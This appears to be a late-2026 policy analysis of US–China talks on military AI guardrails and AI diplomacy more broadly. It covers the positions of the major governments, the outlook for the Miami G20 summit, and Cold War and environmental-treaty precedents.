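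The US and Chinese governments released no joint text on AI, which is probably significant because they released one on other matters the same day. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin agreed on. Its four points concern the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons, and none mentions AI. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that all three governments released similar versions, which differ mainly in whose name comes first. If Trump and Xi had agreed on any wording about AI, they could have released it too.

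Bessent's account may still be accurate, because Chinese summaries of such meetings are selective and the principle he describes is close to what Xi said in public. But the two countries' earlier conduct is a reason for caution. Neither the United States nor China endorsed a declaration on responsible use at an international conference on military AI in Spain in February 2026, though 35 of the about 85 countries present did.

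Even a published promise would be hard to check. A strike ordered by a general looks the same from outside as one ordered by a program. An officer who has twenty seconds to approve a target chosen by a computer is "involved", though he may not have time to question the choice. Each side would have to rely on the other's word or on spies, and would have a strong incentive to automate more if it thought its own officers were too slow.

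### What do the governments want?

The US government wants to lead in AI and avoid rules that might slow American companies. Before the September summit, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is." Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he still opposed worldwide rules on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. His support for guardrails is a change of position, but it extends only to a deal between two countries. Bessent said that the understanding on military AI would not affect the competition, and called America's technological lead its best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

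The administration has chosen voluntary measures at home. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and committees of company directors. The accord has no legal penalties and places no duty on China or any other government. It is also a weak basis for the domestic incident reporting that the channel with China would need.

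China has been more willing to discuss international rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help poorer countries develop AI. A year later China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). These proposals are meant to spread the technology and share influence over its rules, but they do not include a limit on China's own computing.

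China also wants American chip restrictions to end, and the two aims are hard to separate. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the new American rules on rented chips. NDTV adds that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. A government that expects to stay behind in hardware has reason to support restraint, whatever it thinks of the danger. Xi's concern about safety may still be sincere, but his speeches alone cannot show what China would give up. An offer to let foreigners inspect a Chinese data centre would be much better evidence.

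**The European Union** wants legal duties for developers and has already adopted them in its own law. It signed the Council of Europe convention and supported the declarations from all four summits. European regulators can influence American companies because those companies want European customers. The regulators have much less influence over a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory. The EU is also not part of the American–Chinese dialogue.

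**Countries with little computing power** mostly ask for access. In July 2024 more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution at the UN General Assembly that called for help with training, infrastructure and technology. India made access a main theme of the New Delhi summit. A limit on chips would have to offer these countries something in return for their support, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did.

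Their position may have worsened in November. KJZZ reports that Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, and announced penalties for those that try. If he carries this out, many countries will have to rent computing from the United States or turn to China, whose supply of chips is limited. They would then depend on foreign governments for both access to AI and protection from its accidents. They have a vote at the UN, but the United States, whose cooperation they most need, has rejected UN control of AI.

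### The meeting in Miami

Trump and Xi's next chance to put the guardrails in writing is the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) quotes Trump as saying Xi will attend. It also reports that Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov will lead the Russian delegation, so another meeting of all three presidents looks unlikely.

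The Miami summit's official programme is poorly suited to agreeing new restrictions. According to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, the American hosts have reduced sixteen working groups to four tracks and made deregulation the main focus. AI appears on the agenda as an innovation to promote. India is likely to support the emphasis on growth while pressing the interests of developing countries. Any progress on AI safeguards would therefore probably come from a private meeting between Trump and Xi, and chips could easily take up most of that meeting. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told NDTV that Xi's officials needed to "negotiate night and day" before the summit to stop further American export controls.

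Chris McGuire, the former American security official, said at a discussion reported by VOA that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He still thought talks could help both governments understand the risks and gain some confidence in each other.

### How older regimes began

The incident channel has a close precedent in the Cold War. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum on a direct link between their capitals. An annex specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the teleprinters at each end. In 1971 they also promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. No comparable text on AI is public, although the September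 agreement is only a few months old.

The hotline did not limit any weapons. The first limits on long-range missiles came nine years later, after the Soviet arsenal had more than tripled. The two governments also set up the hotline after a crisis that had frightened both. The incidents of 2026 were much milder, and both governments still seem to regard losing the race as the greater danger.

Treaties on pollution began more like the UN panel, with scientific advice and general promises. For the ozone layer, governments went from a framework convention to the Montreal Protocol in only two years. Climate change took longer. Governments set up a scientific panel in 1988, signed a framework convention in 1992, and agreed on binding cuts, only for rich countries, in 1997.

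Governments that followed the nine-year timetable of climate diplomacy would be negotiating over a very different computing industry by the end. If the capacity that chip companies add each quarter kept doubling at its recent pace for nine years, which is unlikely, it would end up about 4,000 times as large.

Three years after the Bletchley summit on AI, neither the United States nor China has publicly proposed a limit on computing that it would accept for itself. In this respect, AI diplomacy is behind even the failed 1946 effort to control atomic energy. Less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States had presented a plan for international control, and the Soviet Union had responded with its own.
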